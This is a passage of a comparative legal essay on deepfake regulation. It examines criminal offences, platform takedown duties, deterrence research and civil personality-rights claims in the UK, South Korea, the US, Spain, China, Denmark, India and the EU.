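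The satire argument depends on the offence's broad definition of an intimate image, which includes pictures of someone on the toilet or in boxer shorts as well as pictures of people having sex. A professional artist might make a realistic picture of a prime minister on the toilet, and could hardly claim to believe the prime minister had agreed to it. Bryant noted that without a reasonable excuse defence, making the picture could be a crime while sharing it was not, because the sharing offence already had a similar defence. He thought it "extremely unlikely" that anyone could have a reasonable excuse for making a fake that showed sexual activity.

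Bryant applied the criteria from the 2012 *Von Hannover* and *Axel Springer* judgments to decide how much protection the subject needed. The subject's fame and the contribution to public debate both favoured the artist. He also compared the fake with a defamatory statement, although he accepted that the two were "not directly analogous". An obvious satire was unlikely to harm reputation seriously enough to engage Article 8, because nobody would take it for fact. On the side of free expression, the European Court examines limits on satire with particular care.

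This is a sensible answer for the toilet picture, but the comparison with defamation could mislead. If an injury is slight because viewers don't believe the image, then a fake nude captioned as fake also does only slight injury, even though it has no satirical point. The government plainly did not want that result. Its offence makes much more sense as protecting consent and personal integrity than as protecting reputation.

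Bryant also wrote that there was no case law specifically on creating or taking intimate images. This overlooks *Söderman v. Sweden*, in which the European Court applied Article 8 to a hidden-camera film that nobody had shared.

Owen and the barrister Lord Pannick thought the defence unnecessary. They argued that prosecutors could decline to bring unsuitable cases and that the Human Rights Act already requires courts to read legislation compatibly with Convention rights where possible, according to Parallel Parliament. Owen added that AI companies could test their systems with pictures of people who had consented. Parallel Parliament also reports that another Conservative peer, Baroness Cash, had some sympathy with the government's view of Article 10 but thought the defence too broad.

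Owen is right about the testing, at least for ordinary purposes. Relying on prosecutors is less satisfactory, because an artist needs to know in advance whether a picture is lawful, and the UN Human Rights Committee objects to speech laws that leave too much to officials' discretion. Cash's position seems the best of the three. Parliament could have written a defence for satire of public figures that shows nothing sexually explicit, and spared victims an argument about what else might be reasonable, but it kept the general defence and required ministers to publish a review of it within two years.

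The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, also criminalised making or supplying tools for creating these images. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a law firm's guide, says the Act took effect on 29 June. The *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* says that courts with the power to order an image's deletion must give reasons if they decide not to.

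According to the Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary ECHR memorandum* (2026), prosecutors must show that a reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied a tool for abuse. They do not have to prove that the defendant meant it for that use. The defendant can then avoid conviction by proving that they took all reasonable steps to prevent misuse. The memorandum defends this arrangement under the rights to a fair trial and to property but does not analyse the offence under Article 10. That omission matters little for an app that advertises undressing women, but it could matter more for someone who publishes a general image model or research code that others adapt.

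### Possession and viewing in South Korea

South Korea criminalised making sexual deepfakes in 2020, but only if the maker intended to distribute them. In August 2024, reports of Telegram groups that traded fakes of schoolgirls, teachers and female soldiers caused a national scandal. The National Assembly then removed the intent requirement and made it an offence to possess, buy, store or view the material. The changes took effect that October.

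During the debate, a parliamentary committee proposed limiting the new offence to people who acted "knowingly". Critics feared that defendants would say they had not known the images were fake, and the Assembly removed the word before the final vote. The general rules of Korean criminal law still require intent, so someone who opens a message without knowing what it contains should not be guilty. But removing the word made it harder to predict how the courts would treat a viewer who says they thought the images were genuine pornography.

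A ban on viewing is easier to justify for child sexual abuse material, because every customer supports a trade in the abuse of children. That argument partly applies to the Telegram groups, whose members asked for fakes of women they knew and rewarded the people who made them. On Citron's view of sexual privacy, each viewing also wrongs the victim again.

South Korea's offence covers people who view sexual deepfakes as well as those who collect or buy them, which raises a problem of proportionality. Someone who watches one clip in a group chat has done much less than the person who made it, and may be very young. About four in five of the people South Korean police caught for deepfake sex crimes in 2024 were teenagers. Prosecutors and judges can treat a 15-year-old viewer leniently, but viewing is still a crime. A law limited to people who pay for, request or collect fakes would restrict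 less and still reach most of the demand.

Korea's ban on viewing sexual deepfakes could also catch journalists and researchers. A reporter who joins a Telegram group to expose it has to look at what its members post. Korean judges can excuse conduct that does not violate accepted social rules, which may be enough to protect a careful newspaper. A specific exception would give the newspaper more confidence before it began investigating.

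### The First Amendment problem

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May 2025. Its criminal provisions cover real intimate images and "digital forgeries", meaning intimate depictions of an identifiable person that are created or altered by technological means and look authentic. To convict someone for publishing a real image, prosecutors have to show that the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Nobody can expect privacy for an event that never happened, so Congress had little choice but to replace that requirement for forgeries with lack of consent to publication.

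The same change makes the law harder to defend in court. American judges usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, which requires them to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts have mostly upheld laws on real intimate images. The highest courts of Vermont, Minnesota and Indiana upheld theirs under strict scrutiny between 2019 and 2022, while the Illinois Supreme Court upheld its state's law under a more lenient test.

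Privacy was central to these judgments. In Vermont's *State v. VanBuren* (2019), a woman had sent nude pictures to a man through Facebook, and another woman got into his account and posted them publicly. The judges upheld the law but dismissed the case because the prosecution had not shown that the woman in the pictures could reasonably expect the man to keep them private. A court that gives privacy this much weight will want to know what other interest justifies the law when the picture is fake.

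A sexual deepfake discloses no private fact, and a clearly labelled one may assert no fact at all. Even a deliberate lie has some constitutional protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography that involved no real child.

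Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, concludes that AI-generated sexual images remain protected speech under current doctrine because they do not fit comfortably into exceptions such as obscenity. Mei sees this as a sign that free-speech law is losing contact with its democratic purposes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act could still be upheld, since a government can restrict protected speech if its law survives strict scrutiny. The Vermont judges upheld their state's law even though they also declined to recognise a new exception for intimate images.

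Citron best answers the objection about private facts by arguing that the interest at stake is control rather than secrecy. If intimate-image laws protect a person's power to decide whether to appear in sexual material at all, a fake overrides that decision as completely as a leaked photograph does, even if the fake is labelled.

*Ashcroft* left open whether governments could punish people for pictures that put a real child's face on another person's naked body, but US federal appeal courts have since upheld convictions for making or possessing them. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), one of these courts applied strict scrutiny and recognised that nobody had abused a child to make the picture, but found a compelling interest in protecting the identifiable child from the harm it caused. These rulings show that American constitutional law takes seriously the injury an invented sexual image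 can do to a real person. They do not settle the law for adults, because judges give governments more room when they protect minors.

A conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act requires lack of consent, harm or intent to cause it, and subject matter that is not of public concern. These limits should protect most political satire. They also make the law easier to defend when the person depicted is a private individual than when they are a councillor, because a court in a councillor's case would also have to deal with *Falwell*.

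The federal offence covers only pictures that look authentic, so someone might be able to humiliate a person with a fake nude and avoid the offence by putting a large "AI" watermark across the body. A caption under the picture in a group chat probably would not be enough, because the picture itself would still look real. California closes this gap with a rule that a disclaimer is no defence, but its law can then no longer be defended as aimed at deception.

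An American version of the English creation offence would be much more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home. It later refused to extend that protection to child pornography, and a government could argue that sexual deepfakes also have identifiable victims. But the law would cover deepfakes that people make or watch alone and never publish, and the victims may not know about them. A ban on viewing like South Korea's would face the same objection.

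### Removal within 48 hours

Many victims care more about getting a picture taken down than about a prosecution. Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required covered platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to locate the image, and a statement of the person's good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, can treat a platform's failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive practice and seek civil penalties.

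The UK's Crime and Policing Act sets the same deadline. According to *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a human-rights memorandum from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the duty applies to social media and search services, and covers copies and images that the provider recognises as substantially the same. A platform that fails to act promptly could be fined up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, according to *Non-consensual intimate images*, the law firm JMW's summary of the government's announcement. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, reports that individuals can also face criminal liability.

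One objection to takedown rules is that people will report things they merely dislike. A politician could report an embarrassing but genuine video, or a campaigner against pornography could report the work of consenting performers. Platforms have an incentive to remove too much, because they lose only a few posts by doing so and may face a large penalty for removing too little. Shorter deadlines make it more tempting to delete posts before checking them. Donald Trump gave critics an example before he signed the American law, when he told Congress that he planned to use it himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

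DSIT relies on several safeguards. The report must come from the person depicted or someone acting for them. A provider may refuse it if it considers that the report came from anyone else, or that the image is not an intimate one shared without consent. Users whose posts are removed can complain to the provider. Providers must also consider free expression when they design their systems, and their liability depends on those systems as a whole rather than on each wrong decision.

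The American safeguards are weaker. Platforms have legal protection if they remove material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful, but the Act gives the poster no formal way to contest the removal. American copyright law, from which Congress borrowed the idea of notice and removal, lets the poster send a counter-notice and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. Adding both provisions to the Act would reduce the incentive to abuse the system. But a counter-notice should not automatically put an intimate image back online, since that would let an abuser undo the removal by lying.

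Mei raises the more basic constitutional objection that deciding what to publish is an editorial choice, so a government that orders platforms to moderate content interferes with their own speech. This objection seems stronger against laws that tell platforms how to rank political posts than against a duty to remove an identified image whose publication is a crime. The weak point of the American removal duty is that platforms must act on a complaint, before any court has found the image unlawful.

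An experiment from before these duties existed suggests that a legal obligation can make a platform much more likely to remove intimate images. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people on X, then reported half as copyright infringements and half under the platform's own policy against non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

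The sample was small, it involved a single platform, and no real person was complaining. Even so, technical difficulty does not easily explain the contrast, because X deleted nude images within about a day when copyright law gave it a reason to. Copyright is a poor remedy, since it usually belongs to whoever took the photograph. A woman may be able to use it against a fake made from her selfie, but not against one made from a photo a friend took.

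Even a reliable removal system leaves victims searching for copies. In its *Statement* (2026), Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, decided to recommend "hash matching" for certain services. Ofcom explains that the software turns an image into a digital fingerprint, which a platform compares with the fingerprints of new uploads. The same or a similar picture produces a match. But a new fake made from the same original photograph is a different picture, and the old fingerprint may not match it.

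The recommendation took effect on 30 September 2026. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by late October the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two unnamed adult sites. Several services were installing the fingerprint system run by StopNCII, and several others had blocked visitors from the UK. A block hides the picture from some of the people most likely to know a British victim, but leaves it online for everyone else.

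Removing content cannot help someone whose blackmailer has not yet posted anything. *Deepfake Sextortion in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (2026) argues that platform duties focus too much on content and miss this stage, when a believable threat can already force someone to pay or keep quiet. On free expression, it argues that a fake made to extort someone is coercion rather than political comment, even if the target is a politician.

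### Whether the laws deter anyone

A week after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed down, saying that an important service provider had withdrawn. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) studied what happened on the anonymous forum 4chan and on two large pornography sites that they did not name.

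They collected data on weekly activity from November 2024 to September 2025. For each section devoted to fakes or AI images, they combined other pornographic sections of the same site into a comparison group whose activity had followed a similar course before the vote. They estimated the effect as the difference between the section and its comparison group after the vote.

| Site and section | Weekly difference from the comparison | Result |
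|---|---|---|
| Site A, fakes and deepfakes | 737 more posts, 111 more newly active contributors | Larger than for any comparison section |
| Site B, AI-generated | 103 more posts, 11 more newly active contributors | Larger than for any comparison section |
| Site B, fakes | 17 more posts | No clear effect |
| Site B, celebrities | 65 fewer posts | No clear effect |
| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 more posts | Larger than for any comparison section, but there were only nine |

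The researchers also read a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan section and found that 86.1% asked for sexual fakes. Many posts described the target as a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate, so most victims seem to have been private people. The researchers found no sign that any of the three sites was removing material.

These results make it very unlikely that the new law caused a large, immediate drop on these sites. They do not show that it made things worse, although Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro sometimes write as if it did. MrDeepfakes' former users probably moved to other sites, and the study cannot separate their arrival from the effect of the vote. Activity on Site A began to rise in March, before the vote and MrDeepfakes' closure. AI tools were also improving quickly, so AI images would have increased faster than ordinary pornographic ones with or without a law.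 Site B's "AI-generated" label also covers pictures of people who do not exist.

The timing limits the study even more. Its data end almost eight months before platforms had to comply with the 48-hour rule and the FTC could enforce it. The study could therefore test whether people changed their behaviour when Congress passed the law, but could not test the effect of enforcement.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the lack of an early effect. The study covered 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025, and found that many members of these communities knew about the new laws but were not worried about them. Their reaction is reasonable if offenders are rarely charged. Owen told the Lords that, according to 2023 research by the domestic-abuse charity Refuge, police recorded more intimate image offences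 each year but only 4% of offenders faced charges. Courts took the images away from the offender in only 3% of cases that ended in conviction.

Medeiros and colleagues also found that experienced users taught newcomers and gave them the files and software they needed. They argue that existing laws focus too little on these suppliers. The British offence of supplying tools, which came after their data, partly addresses this gap. They also point to Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, whose ban on models of real people showed that a hosting company could act effectively.

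Weak deterrence matters for human rights because a restriction on speech has to be capable of achieving its purpose. If a criminal law does not reduce abuse, a government cannot justify it by pointing to the amount of abuse. McGlynn (2024), in *Criminalising the Creation and Solicitation of Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, argues instead that criminal law expresses society's disapproval, and that its absence suggests making these images is normal. This argument has some merit, especially for teenagers who may not realise how serious the conduct is. But a government could defend almost any speech ban this way, so the argument is weak without evidence that people's attitudes change.

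A ban on sharing sexual deepfakes is easier to defend because, even if it deters few people, it lets police identify anonymous posters and courts punish people who have humiliated a victim. The European Court of Human Rights treated identifying the poster as essential in *K.U. v. Finland*. Low charging rates are therefore mainly a reason to improve enforcement. If a state added new crimes instead, it would restrict more speech without helping the victims whose complaints the police already ignore.

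The removal duty succeeds if unlawful pictures come down quickly and lawful ones stay up, whether or not it deters anyone. Researchers could test both by repeating the X experiment with a mixture of valid and false complaints. To show that offences of making and viewing work, a government would need evidence that they lead the police to collections before anyone shares them, or that they reduce the demand for new fakes. More arrests would not be enough, because any new crime produces arrests for conduct that used to be legal.

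## Civil claims over one's face, voice and honour, 2020–2026

A person shown in a deepfake can sue even if the police do nothing. Depending on the country, a civil court can order the defendant to take the fake down, pay damages, apologise or publish the judgment. But the claimant has to pay for the case and identify a defendant. In *Söderman v. Sweden*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that civil remedies can be enough for less serious violations of personal integrity. A state that relies on these remedies may therefore fail in its duty if ordinary people can't use them.

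Many of the claims rely on personality rights, which are private-law rights over attributes such as a person's name, face, voice and honour. Others rely on privacy or data-protection law. The table shows how the main claims apply to the councillor's bribery video and to the nude captioned as fake in the group chat.

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Bribery video | Captioned nude |
|---|---|---|---|
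| Spain: honour and image | Interference without consent; the law presumes harm | Strong, through honour | Strong, through image |
| China: likeness | Someone falsified an identifiable image | Strong | Strong |
| Denmark: draft right | A realistic digital imitation, made available to the public without consent | Strong | Depends on whether the chat counts as public |
| India: interim order | A convincing initial case, and harm that money could not repair | Arguable | Strong |
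| England: misuse of private information | A reasonable expectation of privacy that outweighs free expression | Weak, because taking bribes is not a private matter | Fairly strong, but untested |
| EU: data protection | Unlawful use of personal data, plus damage if the claim is for compensation | Arguable | Arguable, though a small private chat may be exempt |

### Honour and likeness in Spain and China

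Spain gives honour an unusually firm legal basis. Article 18 of its constitution guarantees honour, privacy and one's own image, and Article 20 names all three as limits on free expression. Organic Law 1/1982 lets people bring civil claims to enforce these rights. Once the claimant proves an unlawful interference, the statute presumes harm, so the person in the captioned nude would not have to show that anyone believed it. DLA Piper's *Deepfakes and the law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of several countries, adds that manipulating someone's image can be unlawful even if nobody publishes the result.

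The 1982 law predates deepfakes, but a government draft would name them expressly. As DLA Piper describes it, the draft covers using an AI-simulated or AI-manipulated version of a person's image or voice without their consent, particularly for advertising or similar purposes. It also makes clear that posting a photograph on social media does not authorise others to use it elsewhere. In July 2026 the text was still a preliminary draft.

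The rule about social media would help a person whose holiday photograph was turned into a fake nude, but the emphasis on advertising would not, because people who post fake nudes in group chats rarely do it to sell something. The 1982 law allows caricatures of public figures if they follow social custom, and judges would have to decide whether this includes photorealistic parodies.

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, addresses the technology more directly. Article 1019 forbids infringing someone's image rights by "falsification through information technology", as the law firm A&O Shearman translates it in *Zooming in on AI*. Earlier Chinese law covered only uses for profit. The Code dropped that condition, which matters for sexual deepfakes because many people make them for amusement or revenge. The claimant still has to be identifiable.

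A&O Shearman reports that Chinese courts have held that swapping someone's face on an app infringes image rights. In June 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled on a claim by a woman who made short videos in traditional Chinese dress. A face-swap app's operator had turned her videos into templates so that paying users could put their own faces on her body. The court rejected her image-rights claim because viewers could not identify her from the clothes, movements and setting that remained, but it upheld her personal-information claim because the software had to analyse her face before replacing it and she had not agreed to that.

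The result shows a limit of any right based on likeness. In a pornographic face-swap, the actress whose face appears has a claim, but the performer whose body appears may not, even though neither consented. The Beijing judgment gives the performer another basis for a claim, but only where the software processes the performer's own face.

Chinese courts have applied similar reasoning to voices. According to DLA Piper, courts have found infringement where companies fed a person's recorded voice into an AI system, sold products with synthetic celebrity voices, or built an AI companion from a celebrity's name, likeness and character. The Civil Code lists some uses of a likeness that don't require consent, including news reporting but not satire. A European state that copied the rule would have to add an exception for satire to comply with the right to free expression.

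### Denmark's copyright-style right

A person shown in a deepfake normally has no copyright claim. The Danish government proposed to change this in a draft law released for consultation on 7 July 2025, with parliamentary debate planned for the following winter. *Modern problems (do not) require modern solutions*, by Portante D'Alessandro, analyses that draft, and any final law may differ.

The draft uses a "neighbouring right", like those performers have alongside authors' copyright. It would let people prevent realistic, digitally generated imitations of their personal physical characteristics from being made available to the public. Performers would get an additional right against imitations of their performances. A claimant would not have to prove that the imitation was defamatory, that anyone believed it or that it caused harm. But the right would not cover a fake that its maker keeps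 private, and someone depicted in a fake shared in a group chat would have to persuade a court that the chat was public.

The generous exceptions cover caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, criticism of power and social criticism, unless the imitation amounts to misinformation that would seriously harm other people's rights or interests. They should protect BuzzFeed's Obama video but not the forged bribery video. A parody that loses its caption as people repost it is a difficult case. The exception would protect artists better if courts judged each publication separately, so that the original artist was not liable when someone else removed the caption.

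A similar Dutch proposal goes further by covering the creation of a deepfake as well as its distribution. But in September 2025 the Dutch cabinet replied that existing law was sufficient. Portante D'Alessandro also thinks copyright is the wrong tool, and wants governments instead to strengthen existing enforcement and cooperate to remove harmful material across borders.

In an experiment by Qiwei and colleagues, X acted on copyright complaints but not on complaints about nudity, which is one practical reason to use copyright. A Danish right might not get the same response, because X was following an American procedure for American copyright, and American law doesn't treat a face as a copyright work. Denmark would still have to make foreign platforms act on its new right.

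### India's interim orders

Article 21 of the Indian constitution protects life and personal liberty. The Supreme Court has interpreted it to include privacy, dignity and, in *Subramanian Swamy v. Union of India* (2016), reputation. In that case the court relied on the right to reputation to uphold criminal defamation, which can carry a prison sentence. Treating reputation as part of the right to life can therefore lead a court to uphold a penalty that the UN Human Rights Committee considers never appropriate for defamation. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that people can enforce Article 21 against private parties as well as the state.

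Verma (2026), in *Borrowed Clothes*, notes that no Indian statute names personality rights. Claimants have asserted them anyway. In almost any week of 2026, Verma writes, a film star, cricketer or television personality was in the Delhi High Court complaining that someone online was using their face.

The film actor Preity Zinta sued Google and others in the Bombay High Court over deepfakes, altered pictures and chatbots that imitated her. Her lawyer said nearly 275 websites carried such material. On 3 July 2026 the court asked the parties to devise a takedown procedure that would also protect lawful content, as Mahajani reported in *'Case Made Out For Protective Relief'*. News that Justice Madhav Jamdar had ordered the material's removal came five days later.

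Jamdar reasoned that Zinta had built a valuable public identity over more than 25 years and that the fakes could seriously damage her reputation. According to The Pioneer's *Bombay HC orders removal of Priety Zinta deepfakes* (2026), Jamdar warned platforms that failing to act promptly would amount to facilitating violations of fundamental rights. The Pioneer describes the order as covering all fake and manipulated content featuring Zinta, while Bar and Bench's *Relief to Preity Zinta as Bombay High Court orders takedown* refers to "specified" deepfakes. An order limited to specified posts is much easier to justify than a general one, because a judge can look at the posts first.

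Jamdar made a similar order for the actor Shruti Haasan, reported on 3 September. Haasan complained about deepfakes, fake endorsements and unlicensed merchandise. Jamdar granted an interim injunction against several defendants who had not responded after several weeks. Others promised to remove material once her lawyers supplied the links. Joshi reports in *Bombay High Court grants actress Shruti Haasan interim relief* that Jamdar found "irreparable injury" to Haasan's goodwill, reputation and commercial interests. Damages could not repair the injury, because people can copy a deepfake without limit once it is online.

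That is a good reason to act before trial, but the constitutional reasoning is weaker. In both cases, Jamdar based personality rights partly on Article 21 and partly on Article 19, which guarantees freedom of speech. Freedom of speech might include deciding what one's own face and voice express, an idea close to Kirkpatrick's argument about authority. But Article 19 also protects someone who parodies Haasan. The constitution lets the state restrict speech for listed purposes such as decency and defamation, so a judge still has to say which purpose applies and whether the restriction is reasonable.

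In October the Delhi High Court made orders for two more actors, Vijay Deverakonda and Kangana Ranaut, who is also a member of parliament for the governing BJP. Both had asked the court to stop the circulation of false news and obscene AI-generated content, according to Srivastava in *Delhi High Court issues notice on Kangana Ranaut, Vijay Deverakonda's pleas*. Justice Vikas Mahajan told social media platforms to remove identified content about Deverakonda, Thapliyal (2026) reported in *Delhi High Court Protects Actor Vijay Deverakonda's Personality Rights Against AI Deepfakes*.

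Ranaut sued Meta and others. At a hearing on 8 October, Mahajan asked her lawyer to specify which defendants she wanted a takedown order against, and set the next hearing for 3 February 2027 (IANS, *Delhi HC issues summons on Kangana Ranaut's plea*, 2026). Within days, the court restrained unauthorised use of her name, image, voice and other attributes, including through deepfakes. *Delhi High Court Protects Actor And BJP MP Kangana Ranaut's Personality Rights* (Thapliyal, 2026) also mentions false quotes. Such a restraint could affect political argument for almost four months before the parties are due back in court.

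Other orders have been broader in whom they bind. In July, another Delhi judge granted the actor and BJP politician Ravi Kishan an injunction without hearing the other side. Prokerala's *Delhi HC grants injunction in favour of Ravi Kishan* lists social media accounts, websites, domain registrars and unidentified "John Doe" defendants among the targets of the suit. The record of the Delhi High Court's *Abhishek Sharma vs Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026), a cricketer's case, names 19 defendants. They include fan accounts, jersey sellers, Amazon, Meta, X and two government departments. ("Ashok Kumar" is the Indian equivalent of John Doe.)

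Verma and Luthra (2026), in *Regulation By Injunction*, see Indian courts as shaping the country's AI policy through such cases, since AI reached the courts before Indian law had fully settled how to govern it. A court that asks an actor's lawyers and Google to design a takedown procedure is close to legislating, but without hearing from users, journalists or satirists. Hasan and Sara (2026), in *When Personality Rights Become Shortcut To Restrain Speech*, ask how Indian law should distinguish identity from expression. This is difficult in Haasan's case because a sexual deepfake, an unlicensed T-shirt and a chatbot all use her identity but injure her in different ways, and a critic or comedian might have a good reason to use her face.

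Some of the strongest criticism has come from judges. On 18 September, in a suit by the actor Meenakshi Chaudhary, Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani said he opposed blanket injunctions and that some public figures misuse court orders. Chaudhary's lawyers had divided the links into obscene material, websites making money from her pictures, and unauthorised merchandise. Srivastava reports in *No blanket injunction in personality rights cases* that Bhambhani granted an immediate injunction against the obscene material only, and planned to settle the wider law together with two similar suits.

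This is the right approach for an urgent hearing. An anonymous uploader is unlikely to appear, and a sexual deepfake can spread widely while the court waits. A claim against a website that sells posters can wait for a proper hearing, because damages would cover most of the loss. The three-part test also requires restrictions to be precise enough for people to follow, and Bhambhani's question suggests a problem here, because someone running a fan account cannot be expected to know what is allowed if a High Court judge does not.

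In November, Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav went further and observed that personality rights are not a single cause of action and that merely using someone's identity is not unlawful (Thapliyal, 2026, *Personality Rights Not A Single Cause Of Action*). If other judges agree, claimants will have to prove the elements of a particular wrong, such as defamation, invasion of privacy or false endorsement. That would narrow the orders without leaving victims of sexual deepfakes unprotected.

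### English law and false private information

English law has no general right over one's image. The closest claim is misuse of private information, which judges developed to protect the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention. Moosavian (2026) argues in *Saving ‘Souls’?* that this claim could cover intrusive deepfakes, although no English court had yet ruled on one.

The claimant must first show a reasonable expectation of privacy. Judges consider, among other things, what the information is about, whether the claimant consented and how the intrusion affected them. Information about nudity or intimate relationships normally qualifies. The court then weighs the claimant's privacy against the defendant's freedom of expression, using the European Court's 2012 criteria.

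Moosavian answers the objection that a deepfake reveals nothing private by citing cases about false writing. In *McKennitt v. Ash* (2006), a singer stopped a former friend from publishing parts of a book about their relationship, some of which the trial judge found untrue. The Court of Appeal held that the test is whether information is private, and called its truth or falsity "an irrelevant inquiry". In *P v. Quigley* (2008), a couple obtained an injunction against a novella that portrayed them, thinly disguised, in invented sexual activities.

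*Cooper v. Turrell* (2011) shows how a falsehood can invade privacy. The defendant wrongly published that a chief executive had a brain tumour. To correct this, the executive had to tell the board and clients about his actual health. These facts fit well with Rini and Cohen's idea that people can be harmed by being forced to speak.

Moosavian argues from these cases that, for consistency, a court that would stop someone from publishing a false written account of a sexual encounter should also stop a deepfake of the same encounter, which is more intrusive and easier to believe. The argument is persuasive for fakes that viewers might believe. *Quigley* is the most useful authority for the captioned nude, because the judge found an intrusion into the couple's intimate life even though readers do not expect a novella to report facts.

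Protecting false private information creates a different problem, because claimants can use it to avoid defamation safeguards that do not apply in the same way to misuse of private information. In defamation, claimants must show serious harm, and defendants can win by proving the statement true. English judges also rarely ban an allegedly defamatory statement before trial if the defendant intends to prove it. In *McKennitt*, Lord Justice Buxton warned that courts could treat a claim as an abuse of process if it was really about falsity and the claimant had chosen privacy law to avoid the defamation rules.

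This concern is weak for sexual deepfakes, since the truth of such an image is seldom a matter of public interest. It is stronger for a video that appears to show a party leader being treated for a serious illness, because voters may have good reason to discuss a leader's health even though it is private. In *Mullen v. Lyles* (2025), Mr Justice Fordham allowed for this by treating the irrelevance of truth as a somewhat flexible principle and noting that a judge may have to consider truth when weighing the public interest. Proof of fabrication would then count against the publisher, but a claimant could not use privacy law to prevent any inquiry into a disputed recording.

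English judges also disagree about how much control people have over ordinary pictures. On the traditional English view, the setting has to be private. The European Court's reasoning in *Reklos*, which concerned a photograph of a newborn baby, suggests that any unauthorised reproduction of someone's image at least engages Article 8. Moosavian thinks the *Reklos* approach could cover creating and storing a deepfake as well as publishing it. Courts would also ask whether the fake is satirical, hateful or clearly fictional, to keep the approach from going too far.

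The narrower English view is probably enough for published sexual deepfakes, and it keeps harmless memes out of court. It offers less to someone who discovers an unpublished fake, because English privacy law has given people weaker protection against having their picture taken than against having it published.

### Data protection and the *Russmedia* judgment

A recognisable face or voice is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Anyone who uses it to make a deepfake therefore needs a legal basis, and DLA Piper considers explicit consent the only tenable one in most cases. The person depicted can ask for erasure, claim compensation for damage or complain to the national data-protection authority, which is usually free. In October 2025 the Italian authority restricted a platform that people were using to make fake nudes.

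The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities, so someone who makes a fake and keeps it to themselves may fall outside it. It is less clear whether sharing the fake in a chat among a few friends does too. The GDPR also requires states to make room for journalism and artistic expression, which matters for satire.

The EU Court of Justice decided the most important case about false sexual material, *X v. Russmedia Digital*, on 2 December 2025. In August 2018, somebody used a woman's photographs and telephone number in an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace site, falsely presenting her as offering sexual services. Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. One Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but a second reversed the award because Russmedia was only hosting other people's content. A third asked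 the EU court for guidance.

The EU judges held Russmedia jointly responsible with the advertiser for the personal data in the advertisement. Russmedia had published the advertisement for its own commercial purposes, and its terms allowed it to reuse and pass on users' content. The judges also applied the GDPR's extra protection for information about a person's sex life, even though the information was false.

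The judgment requires a marketplace operator to check, before an advertisement appears, whether it contains sensitive data and, if so, whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse publication unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. The operator must also take security measures against copying. It cannot avoid these duties by relying on the EU rules that normally shield hosts from liability for their users' content.

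The facts of *Russmedia* closely resemble those of *K.U. v. Finland*, in which the European Court of Human Rights required a way to identify whoever had placed a false dating advertisement about a boy. *Russmedia* requires the site to check advertisements before publishing them, which would have helped the boy far more.

The court's reasoning about falsity should apply to deepfakes, at least when they show sexual activity. It is less certain that a simple nude counts as information about someone's sex life. It is also unclear how far the duty to check extends beyond marketplaces. Many social networks have terms like Russmedia's, but checking the identity of everyone who posts about a named person's health, politics or sex life would make anonymous speech very difficult. Advocate General Szpunar had advised the court that Russmedia did not have to check advertisements in advance. His view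 seems too lenient for advertisements offering sex, where the risk is obvious and the category is small, but it is a much more attractive general rule for social media than the court's.

### Property or dignity

These claims do not settle whether a person owns their likeness or whether it is part of who they are. English judges officially reject a right over one's image, yet Moosavian finds that they increasingly use the language of ownership. In a 2009 case about police photographs of a protester, Lord Justice Laws called the individual the "presumed owner" of aspects of the self, including their image. Describing a likeness as property makes a claim sound stronger, but it also suggests that the person could sell it, as owners usually can.

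A famous actor may want to sell the use of their face or voice. Selling can also benefit someone with no interest in fame or money. Bosher's example is the singer Randy Travis, who used a clone of his own voice to release new music for the first time since a stroke. But a background actor may have to sign away the rights to a digital replica of themselves to get a day's work. Bosher also describes software that builds a "digital twin" of an employee from emails, messages and records of how they work. An employee who refuses could lose their job.

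Bosher therefore proposes an automatic right that people could not waive, although it would sit within copyright law. The Dutch proposal is a workable compromise that would let people license deepfakes of themselves, even exclusively, but still object to any that harmed their honour or reputation. An actor could then sell a studio the right to make a sequel without giving it the right to make pornography. A right based on dignity can allow licensing as long as the person can still refuse degrading uses.

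The difference is greater after death. The Danish draft would protect a likeness for 50 years after death, and Bosher and the Dutch proposal suggest 70. Spain already allows 80. Germany protects a person's image for ten years, and its courts continue to prevent grave distortions of a dead person's life on grounds of human dignity. In China, close relatives can sue to defend the dead, and courts have treated the economic value of a name or likeness as inheritable. A&O Shearman counts about 38 American states with a right of publicity, of which about 23 recognise it after death.

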